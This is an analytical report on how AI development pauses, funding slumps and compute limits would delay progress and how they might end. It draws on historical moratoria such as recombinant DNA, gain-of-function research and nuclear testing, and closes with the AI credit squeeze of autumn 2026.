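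That means a partial slowdown delays progress more than it first appears to. Suppose growth in training compute halves on a logarithmic scale, from 5x a year to about 2.2x. If algorithms keep improving 3x a year, as in the worked example, developers lose less than four months of progress in a year. Under the proportional rule, they lose six months a year once algorithmic progress has slowed to its new rate.

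Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and task length in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with the same methods. On a logarithmic scale, task length rose roughly linearly with training compute, with a similar slope in both families. The fit was good, but the lines flattened somewhat at the high end of compute, and two families are not much evidence.

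The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, under which growth slows from about 2028. Systems that can do month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening may indicate, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability grows from two years to seven.

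*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR's measurements now show the time horizon doubling every four to seven months, so milestones are likely to arrive earlier than either version of the forecast predicts. The historical ratio between compute and task length also comes from OpenAI alone. Leaving out human researchers matters less. When Whitfill and colleagues included them, halving compute growth while staff numbers kept rising cut the growth of task length by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

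Their equation can also be applied to a complete freeze. If experimental compute stays flat, algorithmic progress slows gradually. For example, if β is 1 and efficiency is initially growing 3x a year, it would then grow linearly, reaching 2.1 times its starting level after one year and 3.2 times after two, compared with 3 and 9 times under steady growth. If training compute is also flat, developers would be nearly nine months behind after the first year and about 19 months behind after the second. Had algorithms kept their pace, the delay after two years would have been 14 months. By this estimate, a long slump causes more delay per year than a short one.

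### Research done by AI

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only speed-up in which AI systems improve their successors without more hardware. If such a speed-up were possible, money would matter much less. Companies already report that AI makes their research faster.

Tadepalli, at the research organisation GovAI, examines when that process could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The share of research tasks that AI can perform has to rise fast enough, because otherwise the tasks left to people hold up the rest. The amount of research AI produces per unit of compute also has to rise fast enough, because otherwise the fixed stock of chips is spread ever more thinly. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. The estimated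 return is 3.45 for the share of tasks (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for output per unit of compute (0.45 to 2.52).

Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth did. This rate is poorly measured, which is why estimates of the progress lost to a compute freeze range from three to nine months. It also strongly affects whether progress would slow down for long.

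Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and colleagues treat as decisive. The 49 per cent figure is therefore probably too high if large experiments are essential. Ho thinks they often are, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. He expects compute to limit the feedback loop but not prevent it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, takes a middle view. It expects limits on compute to slow progress "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the difference. That investment would be easier under a cap on training than in a slump, when there may be no extra money. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, doubts that even a well-funded company could shift its effort so easily, because if algorithmic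 research was worth more staff and money, the company already had reason to provide them before the cap.

AI systems that do research also cost money to run. They use chips that the developer could otherwise use to serve paying customers, so a company short of cash might have to choose between the two uses. AI-assisted research weakens the link between new investment and progress, but the developer still needs income. A conditional pause that limits only the size of training runs would leave those chips available for automated research.

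### Restarting after a funding freeze or a training limit

**Compute overhang** is computing capacity that builds up during a pause without being used for training, allowing a sudden jump in progress when the pause ends. AI Impacts describes two simple possibilities. A developer might resume progress at its old rate, making the delay permanent, or it might immediately catch up to where it would have been without the pause. The actual outcome falls between the two and depends heavily on what happened to the hardware during the pause.

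After a funding freeze, companies still have to build the capacity they did not order during it. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, according to Epoch AI, and a new chip factory takes four to five. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but that was an exception. The delay in the worked example could therefore keep growing for a while after funding returned.

Existing hardware may be cheap by then, and frontier developers probably use less than half of it. A developer whose funding recovered early could therefore rent capacity that others no longer wanted, as later internet companies used cheap fibre left by the telecoms bust. Developers can rent large blocks of capacity quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting unwanted capacity would give some developers a one-off gain,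 but the world would still have fewer chips than without the freeze.

Better algorithms found during the freeze would help immediately. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, software improvements raise the output of every chip already installed, while hardware improvements affect only newly bought chips. The performance per dollar of AI chips has been rising by about 49 per cent a year. A developer would benefit from that only by buying new chips, and only if chipmakers had kept improving their products while sales were weak.

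A training limit that leaves chip production running has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer's computing capacity quadruples during a 12-month cap, as OpenAI's did in a year of normal growth. When the cap ends, the developer can immediately start a training run four times as large as its last one. In the worked example, that cuts the seven-month delay to about one month, plus the time the run takes. If capacity only triples, about two months of delay remain.

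AI Impacts gives reasons to expect a less complete recovery. Developers learn from each increase in scale, so a very large run goes better if they did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and speed up research, and a company under a cap misses some of these benefits. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a December 2023 post from the same group, found no clear case. In the discussion of the post, land speed records and the American navy between the world wars came up as partial exceptions. But few technologies have an input like training compute, which can pile up while its use is restricted, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that AI would have no overhang either.

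A sudden jump would be worse for safety than the same progress spread over a year. Developers would pass quickly through untested levels of capability, just when studying them might be most useful. A safeguard that met an exit condition on the old model might also fail on one trained with four times the compute. AI Impacts therefore suggests raising a ceiling gradually instead of removing it all at once.

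### Pauses that do not cover hardware

Hardware growth can also make a pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to stop frontier development, with one of them six months behind. If the follower secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. The leader must detect the breach early enough to respond within those 12 months.

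Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so both countries have 16 times as much after two years. By then the follower would need only 5.74 months to close the gap in capability, although the gap itself has not changed. The time doesn't fall further because research speeds up only with the square root of compute, and because the follower also gains by copying the leader, which more chips do not speed up. With less time to react, each country has to monitor the other more closely, which costs more. After 18.9 months, adequate monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

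Gan takes many of these inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations, so the estimates in months shouldn't be read as predictions. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it depends only on the countries' stocks of chips continuing to grow and on more chips making research faster.

Progress in hardware and algorithms also makes a secret training run cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses rates of 1.3x a year for hardware performance per dollar and 3x for algorithms. At those rates, matching the capability of a training run that cost $100 million when the pause began would cost about $26 million a year later and under $7 million after two years. A compute threshold set at the start would miss a growing number of dangerous runs unless the authorities lowered it. Limits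 on chip production would slow the hardware gains, but algorithms would keep improving unless the pause also restricted research.

A developer could, however, use accumulated hardware more safely. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a developer that starts a year late, when its compute has quadrupled. It can follow its original path at the original speed with one-eighth of its compute instead of one-half, which frees three-eighths for safety research. If it kept using half for capability research, it would have four times the compute it had planned for that research and move about twice as fast at each stage. A company with rivals would have little reason to choose the slower course on its own, so the rules for restarting would have to limit how it used the chips.

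## How past investment busts and research moratoria ended

Work on several technologies has stopped, either for lack of funding or by agreement, and later resumed. After the funding busts, money returned because governments or investors found a new reason to spend it. Most of the moratoria ended when someone finished writing rules for the work, though one ended because a rival government broke it. What people did during the interruptions and how dangerous the work was when it resumed varied much more than the reasons for restarting.

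### The two AI winters

AI research went through two long declines in funding, one in the 1970s and one from the late 1980s, which researchers call AI winters.

Before the first decline, governments paid for nearly all AI research. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for it largely stopped. A 1969 law, the Mansfield Amendment, then restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose. That made it harder for the department's research agency, now called DARPA, to support open-ended work at universities. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the main public funder of science. He argued in his 1973 report that AI methods worked on small demonstration problems but failed on realistic ones, because the number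 of possibilities to search grew explosively. British support shrank to a few universities.

Funding for AI recovered in the early 1980s. Companies had begun to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a government plan to build computers that could reason. Britain responded in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme, part of which went to AI. In the United States, DARPA planned to spend about $1 billion over a decade on its Strategic Computing programme. Fear of foreign competition probably did as much to end the decline as any technical success.

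The second decline began when the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed almost at once. Many expert systems ran on these specialised computers, which cost far more than ordinary workstations, but by 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same software. Customers also found large expert systems expensive to keep up to date, and DARPA's new managers cut AI spending in the same period. H. P. Newquist's history *The Brain Makers* counts more than 300 AI companies that had closed, gone bankrupt or been bought by the end of 1993.

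No single decision ended this second winter. Many researchers continued their work under other names, such as machine learning or speech recognition. The next investment boom began only after 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won an image recognition contest by a wide margin.

Research had continued on smaller budgets until then. The LSTM, the older design that Gundlach and colleagues compared with the transformer, dates from 1997. Chips also became far faster because buyers of personal computers and video games paid for the improvements. Investors returned to a field with better methods and much cheaper computing than in 1987. This resembled a compute overhang, although nobody had restricted the use of the chips. A slump now would be less likely to have the same result, because AI accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips and a fall in that demand would also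 slow hardware progress.

Neither AI winter shows whether extra time makes AI safer, because hardly anyone was working on AI safety. Warnings such as Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) did not produce a research field. Researchers in 1993 probably knew little more about controlling advanced AI than researchers did in 1973.

### The internet and telecoms bust

Much better data exist for the bust that began in 2000. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. American venture capital investment dropped from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $40 billion in 2001 and $20 billion in 2003. It had recovered to roughly $50 billion by 2014 and passed the 2000 level only in 2018, before adjusting for inflation.

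Network companies had borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, encouraged by claims that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was doubling about once a year. That was very fast growth, but not fast enough for the companies to repay their loans. Most of the new fibre lay unused, and WorldCom, whose executives had promoted the higher figure, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002.

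Internet traffic kept growing at roughly its old rate throughout the dot-com bust, even as venture investment fell by four-fifths. An AI slump could follow the same course, with few new data centres for several years but wider and wider use of existing models. Any harm that comes from widespread use would then keep growing during the slowdown.

The recovery also benefited from the boom's cheap fibre, which lasted for decades. AI chips don't last nearly as long, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* points out. They lose most of their value within a few years as better ones appear, and heavy use wears them out. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, whose work the article discusses, doubts that a glut of three-year-old chips would help new companies challenge the largest ones, which could afford the latest hardware. After a slump as long as the one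 that followed 2000, developers would have to replace most of their chips, although the buildings and power connections would remain useful.

After the crash, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened accounting and auditing rules in response to the frauds at WorldCom and the energy company Enron. This supports the suspicion that a crash in AI shares would lead to rules about investors' losses. Congress passed no general internet privacy law in those years, and the next generation of internet companies grew largely without one.

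### Safety staff when budgets shrink

The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 are more recent evidence of what companies cut. They came after interest rates had risen, advertising had weakened, and many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The tracking site Layoffs.fyi counted about 165,000 of these job losses in 2022 and more than 260,000 in 2023.

Some of the teams that disappeared had worked on the harms of the companies' own products:

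- Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team, which examined possible harms from new products, in September 2022.
- Twitter dismissed all but one member of its machine-learning ethics group in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.
- Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023. The team had employed about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation had already cut it to seven.

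Microsoft's decision to disband its AI ethics team is hard to explain by a shortage of money. The company was cutting 10,000 jobs, but it had also just announced a new investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that an executive had told the team that the company's top leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI and said its total staff working on responsible AI had grown.

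Twitter treated different kinds of safety staff differently. The company laid off about half of its employees in November 2022, but its head of trust and safety said the initial cut in his department was about 15 per cent. Advertisers cared whether the site removed abusive posts, but nobody paid Twitter to study bias in its algorithms. The protection was limited, since the company soon dropped thousands of contract workers too, including many moderators.

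These cases suggest that safety work is more secure when a product can't be sold without it. At an AI developer, tests that customers or regulators demand would then be less likely to be cut than research into dangers that may appear in later models. But the evidence is weak. Journalists reported the closures because they were striking, and few companies published figures showing whether ethics and safety staff lost their jobs at a higher rate than other employees. The teams also mostly studied existing harms, such as bias and abuse, rather than how to control highly capable AI.

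Since then, companies have also closed safety teams when money was plentiful. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in late 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. One, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

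By contrast, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety work in 2026, also while it had plenty of money. Safety staffing therefore depends on a company's priorities as well as its budget. A downturn sharpens the conflict between safety and commercial work, because managers who must make cuts look first at work that brings in no revenue.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that altered bacteria, such as a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Nobody had fallen ill, but scientists called for a moratorium because they judged that they could not estimate the danger.

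In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes for toxins, and using bacteria to copy DNA from animal viruses. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue. The committee wanted the deferral to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading.

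About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed on precautions for different levels of suspected danger, though they disagreed about how dangerous recombinant DNA experiments were. Researchers would do the safest experiments under ordinary laboratory hygiene and the riskier ones in sealed rooms with filtered air. The meeting also recommended biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, were to remain off limits.

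Those recommendations ended the general moratorium after about seven months, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned them into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Some experiments still had to wait for a suitable weakened bacterium, which took researchers more than a year to develop and get approved.

By the time the riskier experiments began, an escaped organism was less likely to survive than it would have been in 1974. The precautions were meant to work even if the experiments were dangerous, so nobody had to promise that they were harmless. The feared accidents did not occur, and NIH relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had thought. We can't tell how much of the good outcome was due to the precautions rather than the low hazard.

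The guidelines lasted decades longer than the dispute. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. The Asilomar scientists had set aside other matters, including deliberate misuse in biological weapons.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research changes viruses or other pathogens in ways that may make them more dangerous, usually to learn how they could evolve. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes a controversy that began in 2011 after scientists announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Researchers on the virus voluntarily stopped this work in January 2012. They planned to pause for 60 days, but the pause lasted until January 2013.

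The American government imposed its own pause on 17 October 2014, stopping new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more deadly. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017) traces the decision to safety breaches at federal laboratories that had mishandled anthrax and bird flu. The accidents had not involved gain-of-function experiments, but they raised the question of whether even the most secure laboratories could be trusted with viruses deliberately made more dangerous.

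The US funding pause on gain-of-function studies was meant to last until a formal review produced a new government policy. An advisory board took evidence, contractors prepared a long assessment of risks and benefits, and officials then wrote a framework for deciding which projects to fund. Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies* notes that the freeze was supposed to be temporary; it lasted three years and two months.

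On 19 December 2017 the government published the framework, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, citing the framework as its reason in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Under the new process, an independent panel would assess a proposal's safety, benefits, risks and ethics before the health department considered it, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that some experts welcomed the framework but thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

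The exit condition therefore required only that a policy exist, not that any laboratory become safer or any group of experiments prove less dangerous. The review may still have reduced the risk somewhat, because a panel could now reject or change a proposal that would earlier have gone straight to a funding decision. But few projects went through it, and later governments evidently found it too weak. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports new rules that put more experiments under special review. Covid-19 and the argument over its origin had increased the political pressure by then, so the tighter rules are not clear evidence that the 2017 framework had failed.

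### The pause ordered in May 2025

The 2024 rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". The suspension was to last "at least until" officials completed a new policy, due within 120 days.

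That deadline fell on 2 September 2025. The United States Government (2026) issued its policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy keeps the suspension in force until the agencies have published guidance on how to apply the policy and set up an independent body to review projects. The words "at least" had allowed the suspension to continue past the deadline, much as the same words in the 2023 open letter on AI had left the end of that pause undefined.

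The agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance: 120 days in one passage and 180 days, or mid-January 2027, in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, 17 November, and commits the agency to lifting the suspension as soon as the guidance and the review process are in place. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described the projects as paused and showed no such guidance. The pause had by then lasted more than 18 months.

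About 40 projects had stopped in 2025, roughly half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended antibody studies had no direct connection to a pathogen. If they are right, the trigger for the pause was broad enough to stop useful, low-risk work, which then stayed suspended because a deadline was missed.

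Lifting the suspension will not restart every project, because the policy permanently bans federal money for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. A project that merely might produce one of these outcomes can go ahead if the review body is satisfied that it falls outside the ban.

Opinions differ on whether this will make research safer. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be anything "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the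 government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect and treat disease.

The funding ban also has gaps. It mostly allows purely computational design of new organisms, and it does not cover privately funded research, although an institution that takes federal money must report such work. Compliance depends largely on researchers' own written declarations. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

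Officials had to meet the condition for ending the pause, but they lost little by missing a deadline. The pause harmed researchers, and someone studying tuberculosis could do nothing to end it sooner. A developer that pauses its own AI work can end the pause sooner, either by doing the safety work or by accepting weak evidence that it has done enough.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

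Public alarm about radioactive fallout grew after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958. That August, President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year once talks on a permanent ban began on 31 October, and to extend the halt year by year if the talks made progress on inspection. Britain joined, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November.

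The moratorium had no treaty or agreed inspections to support it. Its formal basis weakened further at the end of 1959, when Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first nuclear weapon in February 1960.

At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It blamed the Western powers, citing the French explosions. The Soviet Union carried out its first test on 1 September and more than 50 within about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have done considerable preparation for a series on that scale while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year.

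The testing moratorium sharply reduced new fallout and gave scientists time to improve methods of detecting explosions from a distance. The negotiations also contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. But the situation was more dangerous when testing resumed than it had been in 1958. The moratorium had not limited warhead production, so both sides could build up the means to do more testing later. The American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,200 in 1961. A halt to large AI training runs that did not limit chip production would have a similar weakness.

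### What these cases can show about AI

| Case | What started it | What ended it | Who decided | Danger at the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI funding decline, 1970s** | Disappointing results and a narrower military research budget | Expert systems and fear of Japan | Public funders, later companies | Little changed; almost no safety research |
| **AI funding decline, late 1980s** | Collapse of the Lisp machine market and cuts at DARPA | New methods and cheaper computing | Companies, investors and public funders | Little changed |
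| **Internet and telecoms bust, 2000** | Too much borrowing for too little revenue | New products and returning investors | Investors and lenders | Stricter accounting, but few new rules for internet services |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | Scientists' own warning | Graded containment rules | Scientists, then NIH | Lower |
| **Gain-of-function research, 2014** | Accidents at federal laboratories | A review framework | The American government | Perhaps somewhat lower |
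| **Gain-of-function research, 2025** | A presidential order | Still in force in late November 2026 | The American government | Not yet known |
| **Nuclear tests, 1958** | Fallout and the start of talks | Soviet resumption | Three governments, each for itself | Higher |

Seven cases are too few to show how often pauses work. They are also the famous ones, and histories would probably barely mention a voluntary halt that failed within weeks. The selection also leaves out moratoria that have never ended, so it cannot show whether pauses tend to become permanent, which was Matthew Barnett's worry about AI. The last column is a judgement, since nobody measured the danger before and after.

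The cases give some reason to doubt that an exit condition is enough. Both gain-of-function pauses had one, but officials could meet it by writing a policy. The recombinant DNA rules did more because they changed how people carried out the experiments and delayed the riskier work until weakened bacteria were available.

Commercial pressure makes AI research harder to pause than recombinant DNA research was. In 1974 most of the affected scientists worked at universities on public grants. They lost prestige from a delay of a few months, but their employers did not risk bankruptcy. Genentech, which began commercial use of the technique, was founded in 1976, after the moratorium ended. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a success but argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves the way scientific rivals may. As an example of failure,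 it cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Frontier AI developers compete for customers and investors on a much larger scale than the biologists of 1974 did.

How a pause can be enforced also depends on who funds the work. NIH could stop gain-of-function work by notifying its grant holders that it would withhold funding, and universities that depended on those grants had to comply. No public funder has that leverage over the leading AI developers, which are funded by private investment, loans and sales. To stop their work, a government would need a law or some control over the chips they use.

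The number of actors is less clearly a disadvantage for an AI pause. Only a few companies can train frontier models, fewer than the laboratories that could splice DNA in 1975, so an agreement among them is easier to imagine. But the nuclear moratorium had only three members and still failed, even though it prohibited large explosions that other countries could often detect from thousands of kilometres away. A training run produces no such signal. A pause among the leading companies would also leave out many other companies and countries, as the moratorium left out France, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960.

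## The AI credit squeeze of autumn 2026

From October 2026, investors and lenders became much more reluctant to fund AI data centres. CoreWeave and other neoclouds lost a large part of their market value, and by late November some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded almost 18 per cent. But the largest technology companies kept increasing their spending, and Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares. So far the squeeze has hurt companies that build computing capacity with borrowed money much more than the developers that rent this capacity.

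### From the September sell-off to December

The first sell-off came after Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him. AI and chip shares fell worldwide. The strategist Anthony Saglimbene explains in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* that slower development would probably mean less capital spending, and so lower profits for every supplier. But chip shares recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), helped by the success of a new AI assistant from Meta.

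A longer fall began in October. AI stocks dropped on 8 October after a report that OpenAI was earning much less than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Neoclouds then fell furthest. By 23 October, CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN had each lost well over 30 per cent since the start of the month, according to a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva. That week, the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix called off a share listing for Solidigm, its American data storage business, because of market conditions.

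The price of insurance against default also jumped. Investors buy this insurance through credit default swaps, paying a yearly percentage of the sum insured. In October the price reached records of about 1.2 per cent for Meta, 1.3 per cent for Nvidia and 3.4 per cent for Oracle. For CoreWeave it passed 11 per cent, so insuring $10 million of its debt cost more than $1.1 million a year.

In early November American voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 share index fell 4.4 per cent and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10 per cent from its recent high. Later that month the American government tightened its controls on chip exports, and Jensen Huang abruptly left Nvidia and then returned.

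On 25 November Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported a yield of almost 18 per cent on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds. Default insurance on Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave was at record prices. Good results no longer helped share prices much. Dell's shares fell 7.2 per cent that day, although it had just raised its forecasts for the third time that year.

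### Who pays more to borrow

HeadTopics' *AI Debt Selloff Highlights Risks in Data Center Projects* summarises a Reuters analysis of how the credit spread on each of 110 bonds changed over three months. A credit spread is the extra yield that investors demand compared with government debt.

| Borrower | Median increase in credit spread |
|---|---|
| **Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft** | 0.15 percentage points |
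| **Chipmakers** | 0.30 points |
| **Data centre projects** | 1.18 points |
| **Oracle** | 1.78 points |
| **CoreWeave** | 5.57 points |

The increase would add $15 million a year to the cost of $10 billion in new bonds for one of the four largest companies, and $557 million for CoreWeave. Investors also considered who would pay the rent on each data centre. Spreads rose 0.61 points for Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon, and 2.90 points for Galaxy's Helios campus, which leases to CoreWeave.

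The 18 per cent yield overstates CoreWeave's cost of borrowing for its next chips. A bond pays fixed interest, so when its price falls, the yield to a new buyer rises but the company's payments stay the same. The yield is roughly what CoreWeave would have to offer on similar new unsecured debt, which gives lenders no claim on particular equipment. The company has ruled out such borrowing at current yields. HeadTopics expects it to borrow at 7 to 7.5 per cent instead, through a loan secured on Nvidia chips that would cover more than 90 per cent of the related spending.

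CoreWeave even increased its capital spending, from $9.4 billion in the second quarter to $14.5 billion in the third, and expected $9 billion in advance payments and deposits from customers within three months, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave targets 2028 profitability as AI demand surges*. dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026) reports that the company raised the bottom of its spending range for the year from $35 billion to $37 billion because it planned to deliver capacity sooner. But its finances are still fragile, with net interest costs of $846 million in the third quarter, about four times its operating income (CoreWeave, 2026).

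Smaller neoclouds have lost business as well as market value. Microsoft gave up an option to rent much more capacity in Texas from the British company Nscale, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Insider's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Nscale's site in West Virginia, which is central to a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, has faced construction delays and local protests. Problems like these at a neocloud could delay a frontier developer's computing capacity.

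### Spending plans and cancelled projects

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier. That was $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Their spending plans for the year barely changed during the sell-off. The figures below come mainly from International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

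| Company | Planned capital spending | Latest change or outlook |
|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | About $220 billion in 2026 | Cloud sales growing at their fastest pace in 18 quarters |
| **Alphabet** | $195–205 billion in 2026 | Expects a significant rise in 2027 |
| **Microsoft** | $170 billion in 2026 | Cut from $175 billion |
| **Meta** | $135–145 billion in 2026 | Bottom of the range raised from $130 billion |
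| **Oracle** | $90–95 billion in fiscal 2027 | Up from $55.7 billion the year before |

Meta raised its minimum in October even though its free cash flow, the money left after expenses and investment, had been negative by more than $2 billion in the previous quarter. Its shares fell 7 per cent. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) attributes Microsoft's cut to suppliers that delivered rented computing capacity late, and Microsoft expects its spending to speed up in the first half of 2027, so the cut probably wasn't a response to investors.

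Oracle has come closest to announcing a limit. It expects its capital spending to peak this fiscal year and next, and has promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

Spending forecasts for 2027 are still rising. The rating agency Moody's thinks that Oracle, the four larger cloud companies and CoreWeave could together spend more than $1 trillion, up from over $800 billion in 2026, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). Moody's judges that most of the large companies can take on more debt, but warns that more expensive funding could eventually hold spending back, especially at companies with less financial room. 52 per cent of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey thought at least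 one of the large cloud companies would announce a spending cut within six months.

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that cancellations of data centre projects have doubled and that developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter. That quarter ended on 30 September, before the neocloud sell-off, so October's credit squeeze can't explain the figure. Interest rates were already rising, but many projects also faced local opposition or had trouble getting power.

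Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus planned in New Mexico for Oracle, shows how such obstacles can lead to credit problems. The project had trouble getting air and pipeline permits. Oracle then notified the developer that events beyond its control might excuse it from payments, and HSBC sold about $300 million of the construction loan for roughly 85 cents on the dollar. The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount* notes that banks typically keep such loans.

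### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic raised its $81 billion in the middle of the squeeze. It had to accept a lower valuation than earlier estimates, and within days of the listing on 19 November its shares traded well below the offer price of $83. The fall did not reduce the amount raised, although it could have made a second share sale harder. With the proceeds and its large existing reserves, Anthropic is unlikely to run short of cash soon.

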